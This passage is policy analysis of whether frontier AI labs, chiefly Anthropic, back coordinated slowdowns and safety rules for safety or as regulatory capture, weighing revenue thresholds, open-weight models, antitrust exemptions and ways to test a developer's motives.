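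Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to enable talks between the labs. Law360 reports that AI companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

In March 2026, the White House economic official Ryan Baasch said that concentration didn't seem to be a problem in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He said that the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" and that their models kept leapfrogging each other. An agreement on pace would leave all of these labs in business and might not change the market's HHI, but it would restrict the leapfrogging that he found reassuring.

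### Do safety rules protect the biggest developers?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. The investor Marc Andreessen warned in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives wanted rules that would create a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, compares Amodei's proposals to an approval process that drug companies design to be too expensive for any generic drug to get through.

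This objection applies even to a leader who sincerely fears AI, because he may still prefer the rules his own company would find easiest to follow. A safety program that costs $50 million a year would take less than 0.2 percent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, but 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be easy for Anthropic to follow but impossible for developers who release their models' weights. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning.

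The usual reply is that rules can exempt small companies. An article in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for young companies that aren't at the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no such duties. On open weights, Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

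Thresholds work well for start-ups that build on other companies' models. They work less well for a company trying to overtake Anthropic, because that company would have to cross the threshold to become a serious rival. Fixed thresholds also go out of date as better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Lawmakers would then have to either exempt models as capable as those they now regulate, or lower the threshold and regulate smaller companies.

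A proposal's details are better evidence of its purpose than its supporters' speeches. If the leading developer is six months ahead, a rule that halves every developer's speed extends the lead to twelve months. A rule that halves only the most capable developer's speed lets the follower catch up in a year. A leader that mainly wants protection from competitors should prefer the first rule and resist the second. But a leader may also have honest reasons to prefer the first, since the second lets more companies reach the dangerous level together.

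Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before anyone required it to is some evidence against pure capture, because the company takes on a burden that its rivals may not. But the burden is modest, and a reputation for safety attracts customers and employees.

Share prices are another possible source of evidence now that Anthropic is a public company. If investors expected a proposed law to shield it from competition, its shares should rise when the law becomes more likely. But they could also rise because a slowdown would reduce research spending, regardless of how much safer it made people. To test whether a developer wants a slowdown for safety or for profit, lawmakers could combine a limit on the pace of development with a tax on the research spending it saved. A developer that wanted the limit for safety would have little reason to oppose the tax, especially if the money paid for safety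 research. One that wanted easier profits would lose most of what it hoped to gain.

The most direct evidence would come after a law took effect. If the law worked mainly as a barrier to entry, fewer new developers would cross the threshold and dangerous incidents would be about as common as before. If it worked as a safety rule, incidents should become rarer, including at the largest companies. Because there are only about five frontier developers, either pattern could take years to show clearly. And if the rule was meant to prevent a catastrophe, there might be no ordinary accidents for it to reduce.
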